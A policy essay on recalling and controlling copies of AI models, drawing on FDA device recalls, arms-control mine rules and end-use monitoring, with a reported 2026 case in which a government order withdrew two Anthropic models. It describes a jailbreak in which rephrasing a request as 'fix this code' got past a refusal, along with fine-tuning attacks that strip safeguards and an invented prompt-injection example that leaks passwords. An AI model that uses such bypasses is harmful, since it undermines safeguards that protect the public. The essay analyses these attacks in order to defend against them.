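A signed repair helps only the operators that install it. To take a faulty version out of use everywhere, somebody must contact everyone who holds a copy, find out what they did with it, and track how many copies are still missing. US medical device manufacturers have worked under federal recall guidelines since 1978. Those guidelines offer a standard for judging what happened in June 2026, when a government order first took a frontier model out of use.

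### How a device recall works

Suppose a manufacturer discovers that a batch of its infusion pumps can deliver double the intended dose. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* describes what should happen next:

1. *Assess the hazard.* The FDA considers whether the pumps have already hurt anyone, which patients are at greatest risk, and how serious and how likely the harm is.
2. *Classify the recall.* Class I means a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. Class II means that the pumps may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that serious harm is only a remote possibility. Class III means that harm is unlikely.
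3. *Choose removal or correction.* Removal takes the pump somewhere else. Correction means repairing, adjusting, relabelling, inspecting or destroying it where it is.
4. *Decide how far to go.* The recall may stop at wholesalers or retailers, or extend to every user.
5. *Notify the recipients.* The notice gives the lot or serial numbers, the hazard and what to do.
6. *Check that they acted.* The manufacturer contacts all recipients (level A), between 10 and 100 percent (B), 10 percent (C), 2 percent (D) or none (E).
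7. *Report progress.* The FDA generally asks for a report every two to four weeks.
8. *Close the recall.* The FDA does this once the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts and it is reasonable to assume that the pumps are gone or repaired.

The manufacturer can start a recall before the FDA has reviewed its plan. Under eCFR's *Recall communications*, the recall notice should be brief, contain no promotional material and give recipients an easy way to reply. Recipients should pass it on to anyone they have supplied with the device. If the recall is meant to reduce a risk to health, the manufacturer must also report it to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it. Under eCFR's *Reports and Records*, the report must include the name of every recipient and the number of devices each received.

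Nearly every recall of an AI model would be a correction, because deleting a file on the customer's own machine counts as destroying the product in place.

Withdrawing a hosted model differs from recalling a device because the users never had a copy. It resembles an order to stop distribution, except that it takes effect as soon as the servers stop running the model. A device-style recall is necessary only for copies that cloud partners and customers hold.

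### Compulsory recalls and tracking

The FDA can also force a recall, in two stages set out in *21 CFR Part 810*. It must first give the manufacturer a chance to consult. If it finds that the device would more likely than not cause death or serious harm, it may order the manufacturer to stop distribution immediately and tell hospitals to stop using the device. The order must state the grounds for this finding.

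The manufacturer can then ask for a hearing, which is usually held within 10 working days of the order, and the FDA has another 15 working days to decide. It can cancel the order, change it or extend it into a full recall. The FDA cannot take a device away from hospitals if that would be more dangerous than leaving it in use, unless the hospitals can immediately replace it with an equivalent one.

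A recall also depends on knowing where the devices are. The FDA can order manufacturers to track each unit of certain high-risk devices, such as some long-term implants. eCFR's *Medical Device Tracking Requirements* gives the manufacturer three working days from a request to provide the location of a unit that has not yet reached a patient, and 10 working days to identify the patient if the unit is in use. Patients may refuse to let anyone share their details.

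Some of these tracking rules would suit AI models well:

- The manufacturer stays legally responsible even if it hires another firm to do the tracking.
- It must audit a sample of its records every six months for the first three years, and yearly after that.
- It must record which information is missing and why.
- If a distributor fails to keep records and won't cooperate, the manufacturer must report it to the FDA.
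- A manufacturer that closes down must hand its tracking records to the FDA.

The main difficulty in applying product recall rules to a model is that copies of its file are identical, with no equivalent of the serial numbers that distinguish one pump from another. A hash identifies the version but not the individual copy, so a recall notice can tell customers which file to look for, but the number of copies they should find has to come from the inventory.

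### How well device recalls work

The FDA oversees about 200,000 types of medical device, nearly 4,000 of which needed a recall between 2020 and 2024, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). The agency can compel a recall, but ProPublica reports that it has done so only four times, most recently in 1992, while manufacturers have started about 900 a year themselves. The power may still encourage manufacturers to act, but nobody has much recent experience of using it under pressure.

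Starting a recall is easier than finishing one. Insurance Journal's *Audit Faults U.S. Monitoring of Medical Device Recalls* (2011) reports that GAO found 21 high-risk recalls between 2005 and 2009 in which companies could not correct or remove faulty devices. In Compliance Magazine's *Report Says Insufficient FDA Staffing Limits Oversight of Med Device Recalls* reports that GAO later found that nearly 74 percent of recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 missed the FDA's three-month target for closure. Part of the delay comes from the regulator. MedTech Dive reports that FDA officials told GAO they often lack the staff to review progress reports and check recalls in person, and that closure goes on the "back burner".

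Medical devices that contain AI are a closer comparison. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 such devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in a total of 182 recall events. The most common cause, in 109 events, was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43 percent of the events happened within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

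At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 events remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. The FDA is slow to close recalls, so hospitals may have already stopped using some of the faulty devices, but no one could tell from the public database whether the work was complete.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and found that 43 had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. Manufacturers had recalled 12 percent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2 percent of purely software devices. Manufacturers can repair software with an ordinary update, so this difference does not show that pure software is six times safer. Lee and colleagues note that their own study excluded updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. An AI law should therefore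 define a recall by the hazard it addresses, or developers will be able to avoid the procedure by calling every repair an update.

Ren and colleagues also looked at reports of problems with how people used a device, including uses the manufacturer had not expected. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports, compared with 31 of the other 872. The numbers are small, so the statistical estimate is uncertain, but the difference is another reason for an inventory of model copies to record what each copy is for.

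### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government intervened three days after Anthropic released its two models. The main dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners |
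| Friday, June 12, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic received the directive barring foreign nationals from both models, and suspended access for everyone |
| Friday, June 26 | The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| Tuesday, June 30 | The government lifted the controls |
| Wednesday, July 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow |

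The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans lost access too, because the company could not check nationality in real time. The Axios report of a 90-minute deadline matches Anthropic's account of the order. If the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived, the company had until 6:51 that evening.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be about a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had written a report on the technique. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House.

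Elly Rostoum describes the technique in an essay for CEPA, a think tank. The researchers took open-source code with known weaknesses, added code with planted flaws, and asked the models for a security review. Fable 5 refused, but asking the models to "fix this code" worked. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic and the White House disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had also shown the research privately to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the export controls "harm US cybersecurity" because defenders find and fix flaws every day. The White House maintained that the order was "a last resort"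 after a warning from a credible partner.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case. The government has not published its own assessment, and Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), who tested the old and new safeguards, agreed that both were extremely strong. But much of that evidence, including the account of CAISI's view, comes from Anthropic. The comparison with other models shows that Amazon's examples were easy, but it does not show what Fable 5 might have produced if given the same wording with code that weaker models cannot analyse.

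Accounts of what happened before the order also conflict. Anthropic disputes that the government ever genuinely sought its cooperation. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Both could be true, since officials may have asked Anthropic to withdraw the model without showing it the evidence or giving it time to propose a fix.

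### How the episode compares with the device procedure

| Device procedure | What happened in June | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can consult the agency before an order | The two sides give different accounts | Disputed |
| The order states its grounds | The letter gave no specific details | No |
| A hazard assessment determines the class | There was no agreed scale for jailbreaks | No |
| Distribution stops immediately | Anthropic suspended access for all users | Yes |
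| Users receive a notice and instructions | Anthropic published a statement but had no time for a transition | Partly |
| The firm can have a hearing within 10 working days | Anthropic describes joint work with officials but no hearing | No |
| The agency weighs the danger of taking the product away | The government published no such assessment | No |
| Someone checks that the withdrawal worked | Anthropic's two accounts describe no such check | Unknown |
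| The agency applies a stated test for ending the order | Government researchers tested the repair, but the government published no pass mark | Partly |

The technical part of the withdrawal worked, largely because Anthropic hosted Fable 5 itself or through a few cloud partners. Most of what was missing was procedure, which the government could have supplied without new technology.

A hearing would not necessarily have brought the models back sooner. Allowing for the June 19 public holiday, the device rules would have required a hearing by June 29, the day before the government lifted the controls, and a decision could have taken until July 21. But the rules would also have required the government to state its grounds at the start, so that Anthropic and outside experts could respond to them.

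It would probably also have prevented a compulsory order. The reported jailbreak had caused no known harm, and nothing public suggests that serious harm was more likely than not. The jailbreak looks like a class II or III problem under the device classes. Anthropic could still have withdrawn the models voluntarily, as device manufacturers do.

However, the FDA's threshold is too strict for the worst AI hazards. If withdrawing a model for a week would cost its users $200 million, and a possible attack would cause $10 billion in damage, withdrawal is worthwhile whenever it reduces the chance of that attack by more than 2 percentage points. A regulator that had to wait until the attack was more likely than not would act far too late. An AI statute should allow a recall at a lower probability of harm when the potential harm is greater, but require the regulator to publish its estimates of the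 probability and the harm, with sensitive details removed.

A decision to recall a model should also weigh the harm from withdrawing it. Just Security notes that allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. A week earlier, a US presidential memorandum had told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The government thus exposed its allies to a risk it would not accept for itself. An exception like the one for hospitals in device law could have helped, for instance by letting known defenders keep Mythos 5 while officials examined the jailbreak.

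### What should bring a model back

Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. He describes the June reopening as proceeding in sequence and depending on evidence, which is more than most existing provisions require.

The main evidence was a new classifier. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the few cases when a request gets through, the company expects the answer to lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many.

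A 99 percent block rate offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, so the operator also has to notice repeated attempts and suspend the account. The 99 percent figure applies only to the reported technique, and someone who knows that "fix this code" no longer works will try different words.

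The government's public explanation was vaguer, and no engineer could turn it into a test. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would give the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. These may be good ideas, but it is unclear whether the government made any of them a condition of lifting the controls. A regulator should be able to keep a model offline only because of the hazard, and should negotiate wider cooperation separately.

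Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have given both sides in June more definite terms for their argument.

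However, the first score falls whenever another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though the jailbreak has not changed. That is reasonable if the score is used to decide whether withdrawing the model would stop attackers. But the developer should still have to repair the fault, just as device law still treats a dangerous pump as unsafe when a competitor's pump has the same defect.

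A better restart test would have four parts:

- *The original fault.* Testers reproduce it on the old version and confirm that the repair stops it.
- *Variations.* People who did not build the repair write new versions of the technique. If 300 randomly chosen variations all fail, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of similar ones would succeed.
- *Ordinary work.* The developer measures how many harmless requests the repaired model refuses, so that nobody can pass the test by blocking nearly everything.
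- *Staged return.* The model goes first to users whom the developer can identify and contact, and then to everyone else unless the fault reappears.

The last part explains why Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Its recipients were just over 100 US companies and federal agencies. A regulator could make such an early return provisional. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that clearances for AI devices should lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

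### A worked recall

The June withdrawal did not test the harder case, in which customers run copies on their own machines. The following example uses invented numbers.

A developer learns that version 4.1 of its model sends any passwords it holds to an outside address when it reads a document containing certain hidden text. One customer has already lost files. The developer hosts the model itself and through two cloud partners, and its inventory lists another 400 copies held by 60 customers. The developer treats the fault as equivalent to class I.

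The developer halts its own copies within 40 minutes, and the cloud partners confirm after 55 minutes that theirs have stopped. Tests show that version 4.0 doesn't have the fault, so hosted users get that version back the same evening. They may notice some lost abilities but don't have to do anything.

The 60 customers receive a signed notice with the file's hash and instructions for recognising versions that someone has trained further. The notice requires them to disconnect the model's tools and change its passwords immediately, then delete the copy or replace it with version 4.0. They must also state how many copies they have and pass the notice on to anyone they have supplied with a copy.

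The developer's progress reports use much the same headings as the eCFR's *Recall status reports* and cover only the copies that customers and their contractors run.

| | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients notified | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| Recipients that have replied | 41 | 61 | 66 |
| Copies known to exist | 400 | 424 | 424 |
| Copies confirmed disabled or replaced | 230 | 371 | 412 |
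| Copies still running with tools disconnected | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Copies unaccounted for | 170 | 47 | 12 |

The totals grow because customers report eight contractors and 24 copies that were not in the inventory. The six copies still running on day 7 belong to a hospital that uses them to summarise patient notes. Switching them off without a replacement would be more dangerous than running them without passwords or outside connections, so the hospital keeps them until it has tested version 4.0.

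By day 30 the developer has dealt with 97 percent of the known copies. The remaining 12 went to two contractors, one of which has closed and the other of which does not answer. All 12 were missing from the developer's original inventory. If the developer reported only on the 400 copies in that inventory, it could truthfully claim a complete recall. Progress reports should therefore include every copy discovered so far in the total, and show separately how many the inventory missed.

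The developer also has to check whether the 66 recipients that replied did what they said. If *m* of *N* recipients left a copy running, and the developer checks *n* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one is

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If five of the 66 recipients left a copy running, a level C check of 10 percent, or seven recipients, would have a 44 percent chance of finding at least one of them. A level D check, which would cover two, would have a 15 percent chance. The developer should check all 66, because there are so few and the fault is so serious. It should also ask for records from the machines, because a phone call would only produce the same assurance again.

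The FDA's standard of "all reasonable efforts" might allow the recall to end with 12 copies missing, but unlike a lost pump, a lost copy of a model can be duplicated a thousand times. The developer can reduce the danger by warning the companies whose passwords the missing copies held, but it can't disable the copies unless it built in a way to do so before delivery. The regulator could reasonably end the weekly reports, as long as it published the number of missing copies and required the developer to resume the search if one turned up.

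Four more paragraphs would add these duties to the example clause, again with illustrative figures:

> 8. A developer must keep a current list of everyone it has supplied with a copy. Within 24 hours of deciding or receiving an order to recall a version, it must send each of them a notice that identifies the version, the hazard and the action to take. Recipients must act on the notice, pass it on to anyone they have supplied, and report within 72 hours how many copies they hold.
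> 9. The developer must report weekly to the regulator on recipients notified, replies, copies disabled and copies unaccounted for. If the fault could cause serious harm, it must check every recipient.
> 10. An order to withdraw a model must state the hazard, the grounds and the test that a repaired version has to pass. It must allow continued use where stopping would be more dangerous. The regulator must rule on the test results within five working days of receiving them.
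> 11. The regulator may end a recall only when the developer has accounted for every known copy or has made all reasonable efforts to find any that are missing. It must publish the number still missing.

Open-weight developers could not comply with paragraph 8, because they have no list of recipients. They could at least publish the notice wherever they published the weights.

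## Controlling copies that someone else runs, and what arms agreements teach

The 12 copies still missing at the end of the example recall would have stopped by themselves if the developer had given them an expiry date. Arms law has required something similar of certain mines for more than a century, because whoever lays a mine often loses control of it.

### Weapons that disarm themselves

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers naval mines that explode on contact. It forbids states to lay unanchored mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour of whoever laid them losing control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings. States must do their utmost to make anchored mines that stay in place harmless within a limited time. If a state stops watching these mines, it must warn shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs allow.

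The one-hour limit runs from the loss of control, so it works even if nobody notices that the mine has drifted away or does anything about it. The convention was much weaker as law. States without suitable mines had to convert their stocks only "as soon as possible", and the rules bind the parties to a war only if all of them have joined. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the convention's history, it has never strictly applied in any war since, although it has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

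*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets the newer rule for land mines, which limits failure rates. It covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter and those that soldiers lay outside marked areas. Each mine needs a self-destruct mechanism and a backup. Self-destruction must work within 30 days in at least 90 percent of activated mines. The backup disables the mine by irreversibly using up an essential component, such as a battery. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work.

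If the first mechanism fails in 10 percent of mines and the backup fails in a share *b* of those, the limit requires

$$0.10 \times b \le 0.001, \quad \text{so} \quad b \le 0.01$$

The backup may therefore fail in at most 1 percent of the remaining cases. Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could survive the first month and up to 10 could still work after 120 days.

Having two mechanisms also makes the standard easier to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than one mine in 1,000 stays live, a manufacturer would need 2,995 flawless tests of complete mines. It could instead test the mechanisms separately. With the same confidence for each, 29 flawless tests would show that the first fails no more than one time in 10, and 299 flawless tests with the first switched off would show that the backup fails no more than one time in 100. This works only if the mechanisms fail for different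 reasons, because separate tests could miss a manufacturing fault that disables both.

The protocol lets an army omit these mechanisms if it lays the mines by hand inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. The army must then clear the mines before it leaves, unless another state's forces take over the area and accept the same duties. If an enemy drives the army out, the army's duty to guard and clear the area is suspended until it returns, and the enemy must protect civilians from the mines as far as feasible.

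A drafter could offer AI customers the same choice between a copy of a model that expires and one that stays under the continuous supervision of a named custodian. Before closing down or selling its data centre, a custodian would have to delete the copy or find a successor willing to take on the duty.

### Permission that expires

Many software products already stop working when their licence runs out, but an ordinary licence check is a piece of code that a skilled customer can remove. Expiring authorisation is harder to bypass if the weights are unreadable without permission:

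1. The developer encrypts each copy of the weights with a different key.
2. The customer loads the encrypted file onto a machine whose processors can decrypt data inside a protected area.
3. The machine sends the developer an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software running in the protected area.
4. If that software is the approved version, the developer sends the key in a form that only the protected area can open. It also sends a signed permit with an end date.
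5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.
6. Before the permit ends, the machine requests another. If none arrives, the software stops the model and erases the key.

The separate keys serve as serial numbers, which identical model files lack. The renewal requests also help keep the inventory current, because each copy must be identified regularly to keep running. The encrypted file is unusable on another machine unless the developer authorises that machine too.

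The clock is the weak point in step 6 because the customer may be able to turn it back. The copy therefore needs a backup that works like the mine's battery. A counter in the protected hardware could allow a fixed number of operations and then stop the model, whatever the clock showed. Petrie's proposed off-switch chips also count operations.

The comparison with mines is limited because a mine whose mechanisms fail leaves only one mine dangerous, while a customer that extracts the decrypted weights once can make any number of copies that never expire. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is acceptable for accidents such as a broken clock, but it does not measure protection against theft. The gaps that Thiergart and colleagues found in current chips matter more at a customer's site than in the developer's own data centre, because the customer can take the hardware apart.

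Expiry therefore works well for forgotten copies, contractors that have closed, and customers that would not work hard to break the rules. It is unlikely to stop a hostile state with a well-equipped laboratory.

### One hour or thirty days

The length of each permit determines how long a copy can run after the developer decides to stop it, and how long the customer's service can continue without a connection. Suppose a permit lasts for time *T* and the machine requests the next one halfway through. If the developer revokes permission just after a renewal, the copy can run for the full *T*. If the connection fails just before a renewal, the copy has only *T*/2 left.

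The last column of the table is for a hypothetical customer that loses contact with the renewal service 12 times a year for more than 30 minutes, once every two years for more than 12 hours, and never for 15 days or more.

| Length of permit | Longest run after revocation | Outage the copy always survives | Outages in ten years that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 120 |
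| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 5 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0 |

A one-hour permit matches the Hague rule, but it makes every customer depend on the developer's renewal service, which would be an obvious target for attackers. If that service failed for an hour, every copy would stop, including any that hospitals were using. With a 30-day permit, nobody would notice an hour's failure, but the faulty version in the recall example could go on leaking passwords for a month if a customer ignored the notice.

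The better choice depends on how much harm a copy can do. Suppose all 120 outages stop the model and each stop costs the customer €5,000, for a total of €600,000 over ten years. Suppose also that the developer has to revoke permission once in that time and the customer does not stop the copy voluntarily. A copy with a 30-day permit runs for another 22.5 days on average, or 540 hours. The one-hour permit is cheaper if the faulty copy would cause more than about €1,100 of harm an hour. The ordering agent described earlier was running up €20,000 a minute, whereas a model that only summarises documents might do very little harm in a month.

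A copy could have two permits, a short one for using outside tools and a longer one for running at all. If contact failed, the copy would first lose access to bank accounts and email but could still answer questions. It should stop taking new actions some time before the tool permit expires, or the expiry could leave a series of payments half finished.

A copy on an isolated network cannot renew its permit every hour, but a courier could bring in a new permit every month. The developer could then end the customer's use by not sending one, which the Department of War would hardly accept after its dispute with Anthropic. If the customer's own security office issued the permits instead, the developer would have no power over the copies inside the network, but any copy that a contractor kept or an enemy captured would still expire. Other customers might want a third party to hold a spare renewal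 key in case the developer went bankrupt.

### Promises and inspections

Most weapons do not expire, so arms exporters rely on the buyer's promises and on checks after delivery. A developer would have to do the same with a customer that refused copies that expire.

The main promise is made in the end-user certificate. According to FindLaw's *Non-transfer and use assurances* (2025), the State Department won't license the export of significant military equipment until the exporter, the foreign recipient and the end user have signed one. The foreign parties promise not to resell the equipment, send it to another country or give it to anyone else without the department's written approval. If the end user is a private company, the department can require the company's government to sign too.

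In agreements that let foreign firms manufacture American defence products, a standard clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) applies the same restriction to items "after being incorporated into other items". A model supplier could use similar wording to cover fine-tuned versions.

Under the U.S. Code (2020), the President must run a monitoring programme designed, as far as practicable, to give "reasonable assurance" that recipients follow the rules on use, transfer and security. The duty extends to weapons that the first recipient has passed to someone else. Two agencies share the work:

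| | Blue Lantern | Golden Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | State Department | Department of War |
| What it covers | Sales by private companies | Transfers through government programmes |
| When officials check | Before licensing, before shipment and after shipment | After delivery |
| What they check | Whether the buyer exists, the order is genuine and the goods are where they should be | At least one item each quarter in the course of other duties; for sensitive items, storage and every serial number once a year |

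The Blue Lantern checks before a sale are an obvious model for AI, since a developer can still refuse to hand over the file at that point. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that officials began more than 390 checks in fiscal year 2025 and closed more than 350, and that 27 percent of the closed checks had an unfavourable result. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In nine cases, officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Officials use a watch list to choose which transactions to check, so the unfavourable rate for all arms exports is probably lower.

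After an unfavourable check, the State Department can refuse a licence, remove a party from it or add the party to the watch list. A developer has comparable leverage over customers that want updates and new versions, but very little over a customer that is content to run an old model for years.

### What auditors found in Ukraine and Israel

The war in Ukraine tested enhanced monitoring, the yearly count by serial number, under very difficult conditions. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024), one of two reviews by the Pentagon's inspector general, found that on June 2, 2023, inventories were overdue for more than $1.005 billion (59 percent) of the $1.699 billion in sensitive equipment sent to Ukraine. There were too few American staff, they could not move freely, and until December 2022 nobody had written a procedure for inventories in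 a war zone. The inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons.

By May 2024 the overdue share had fallen to 12 percent, even though the number of items had grown by 81 percent since April 2023. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) credits several changes, including recording more serial numbers before shipment and improving procedures at the logistics hubs. Ukrainian forces also began taking inventories themselves with barcode scanners and reporting the results.

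The remaining gap was in weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine. The US government had to approve these transfers, but no agreement required anyone to tell the American offices in the two countries about every approval. As a result, 30 percent of the items had no inventory data. The same could easily happen with AI if a developer's legal department approved a customer's request to share a model with a contractor and nobody told the staff who keep the inventory.

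Wartime monitoring does not always improve as it did in Ukraine. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon had records for 69 percent of the sensitive items in Israel before the war in Gaza, but only 44 percent in November 2024. The inspector general blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel.

An accurate inventory is also little evidence of how people use the weapons. According to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), American monitoring was not designed to detect use for an unauthorised purpose. As of February 2025, the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations of all kinds, and officials had learned about 12 of them from the news or social media. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. For more than 150 other incidents, it could not show that it had decided whether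 the law required a report.

The most serious limit on borrowing from arms control is that a model can become dangerous through a new use without leaving its authorised machine.

In a report covering April to June 2026, the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees American spending on Ukraine, said that the Department of War had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because capture on the battlefield does not count as diversion and security rules keep some of the State Department's monitoring staff away from the front lines.

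A duty to control copies on a customer's premises should borrow three requirements from arms agreements: the developer registers each copy before delivery, the customer agrees to inspections as a condition of supply, and one named office learns of every transfer. Self-reporting is acceptable where outsiders cannot enter, as long as someone can check the reports against independent records.

### After the weights are public

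An open-weight developer has no customer to inspect and no key to withhold. Some measures remain possible, but none reaches every copy.

| Measure | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting: websites remove the file | Make new copies harder to find | Affect existing copies or private file sharing |
| Public notice of a fault | Warn users who follow the publisher | Reach users whom nobody can identify |
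| Limits on hosting | Stop large cloud companies from running the model for others | Stop people who run it on their own hardware |
| Testing before release | Prevent publication of a dangerous model | Correct a fault that testers missed |

Limits on hosting work better for large models, because most people would have to rent the machines to run them. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them just to hold the weights, or four if the weights are compressed to a quarter of their size. The limits would not affect a model small enough to run on a laptop. Hosting companies would also have to recognise modified versions, which have different hashes from the original.

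Publishing a new model's weights is irreversible, so developers can first host the model themselves for several months. During that time, they can see how people misuse it and fix the problems they find. Defenders can also use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before the developers publish the weights.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Losing control of the copies would matter much less if a published model kept its safeguards whatever anyone did to it. Current methods are far from this. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one model with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Most of the attacks fine-tune the model, while others alter its internal calculations as it runs.

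The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result among those in which the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. All 21 models had at least one result above 0.74.

The score measures willingness to help more than ability. The 21 models had at most about 8 billion weights, and a small model may agree to a dangerous request without knowing enough to be useful. But the result still counts against safeguards that consist of training a model to refuse, because a more capable model with the same weakness would give an attacker more useful help.

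Hossain and colleagues also note that developers often report that their new defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. The best of these defences held for only several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them. A regulator should therefore not rely on a developer's own test.

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data before the main stage of training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models made this way. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments), and resisted all but one of the attacks better than the models they were compared with. Combining filtering with other defences gave stronger protection.

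That is real progress, but the attack is cheap by the standards of a serious adversary. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 8 billion weights, 300 million tokens require

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. One modern chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about ten hours. Finding suitable training material may well cost an attacker more than the computing, and in some fields that is a substantial obstacle.

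Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can remove specialised material about making a pathogen without making the model much worse at other things. But hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a model that is good at writing software will probably be useful to hackers. Filtering also would not help with an agent that malfunctions during a harmless task.

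*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, from training data to monitoring how people use published models. It describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited. A law that assumed tamper-resistant safeguards would therefore require something nobody yet knows how to build.

### Would a duty of control be a ban?

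A duty to be able to stop or recall every copy would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covered. A duty limited to copies under the developer's control, as in SB 1047, would not cover published copies. A legislature therefore has to decide whether the danger from a particular class of model justifies giving up the benefits of open release.

Open weights have considerable benefits. Casper and colleagues note that they allow more open research and testing. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone, and Hugging Face needed one to investigate the July intrusion when commercial models refused to help. Users also keep access if a supplier or government decides to withdraw a model. Maldonado argues that because of the June withdrawal, foreign buyers now see American AI as a "revocable dependency", which benefits Chinese open-weight developers.

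When users can run a model independently of its supplier, nobody can cut them off, which protects criminals as well as hospitals. The benefits of this independence clearly outweigh the danger for most models, but not for one that could help an amateur cause mass deaths, because nobody could reverse the decision to publish it.

A ban in one country would have a limited effect. Hossain and colleagues put the leading open-weight models only several months behind the closed ones, and a foreign developer could publish an equivalent model. The main benefit might be a few months' delay, which is useful if defenders spend that time repairing their systems. A longer delay would require agreement among the few countries whose firms can build such models.

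The most defensible rule would require testing a model after the changes its worst user would make. Independent testers would get the weights, a realistic budget and several weeks to remove the safeguards and add missing knowledge. If the modified model stayed below a stated level of danger, the developer could publish the original and would have no duty to recall the copies. The regulator should set that level in absolute terms, because if it only compared each model with those already available, each release would raise the limit for the next.

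Four more paragraphs would add these rules to the example clause, with illustrative figures as before:

> 12. A developer may supply a copy to run on a customer's hardware only if the copy stops when its authorisation lapses, or if a named custodian supervises it continuously and deletes it before giving up control. Authorisation to use outside tools may last no more than 24 hours, and authorisation to run the model no more than 30 days.
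> 13. No more than one copy in 1,000 may still run seven days after its authorisation lapses.
> 14. A recipient must obtain the developer's written consent before passing on a copy, including a modified version, or putting it to a new use. The developer must add the change to its inventory before the transfer or new use begins.
> 15. A developer may publish the weights of a covered model only if independent testers have tried to remove its safeguards and found that it stays below the regulator's danger limit. Paragraphs 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14 do not apply to copies of published weights, but the developer must publish notices of serious faults. Large firms that host the model must still comply with paragraphs 1, 2 and 4.

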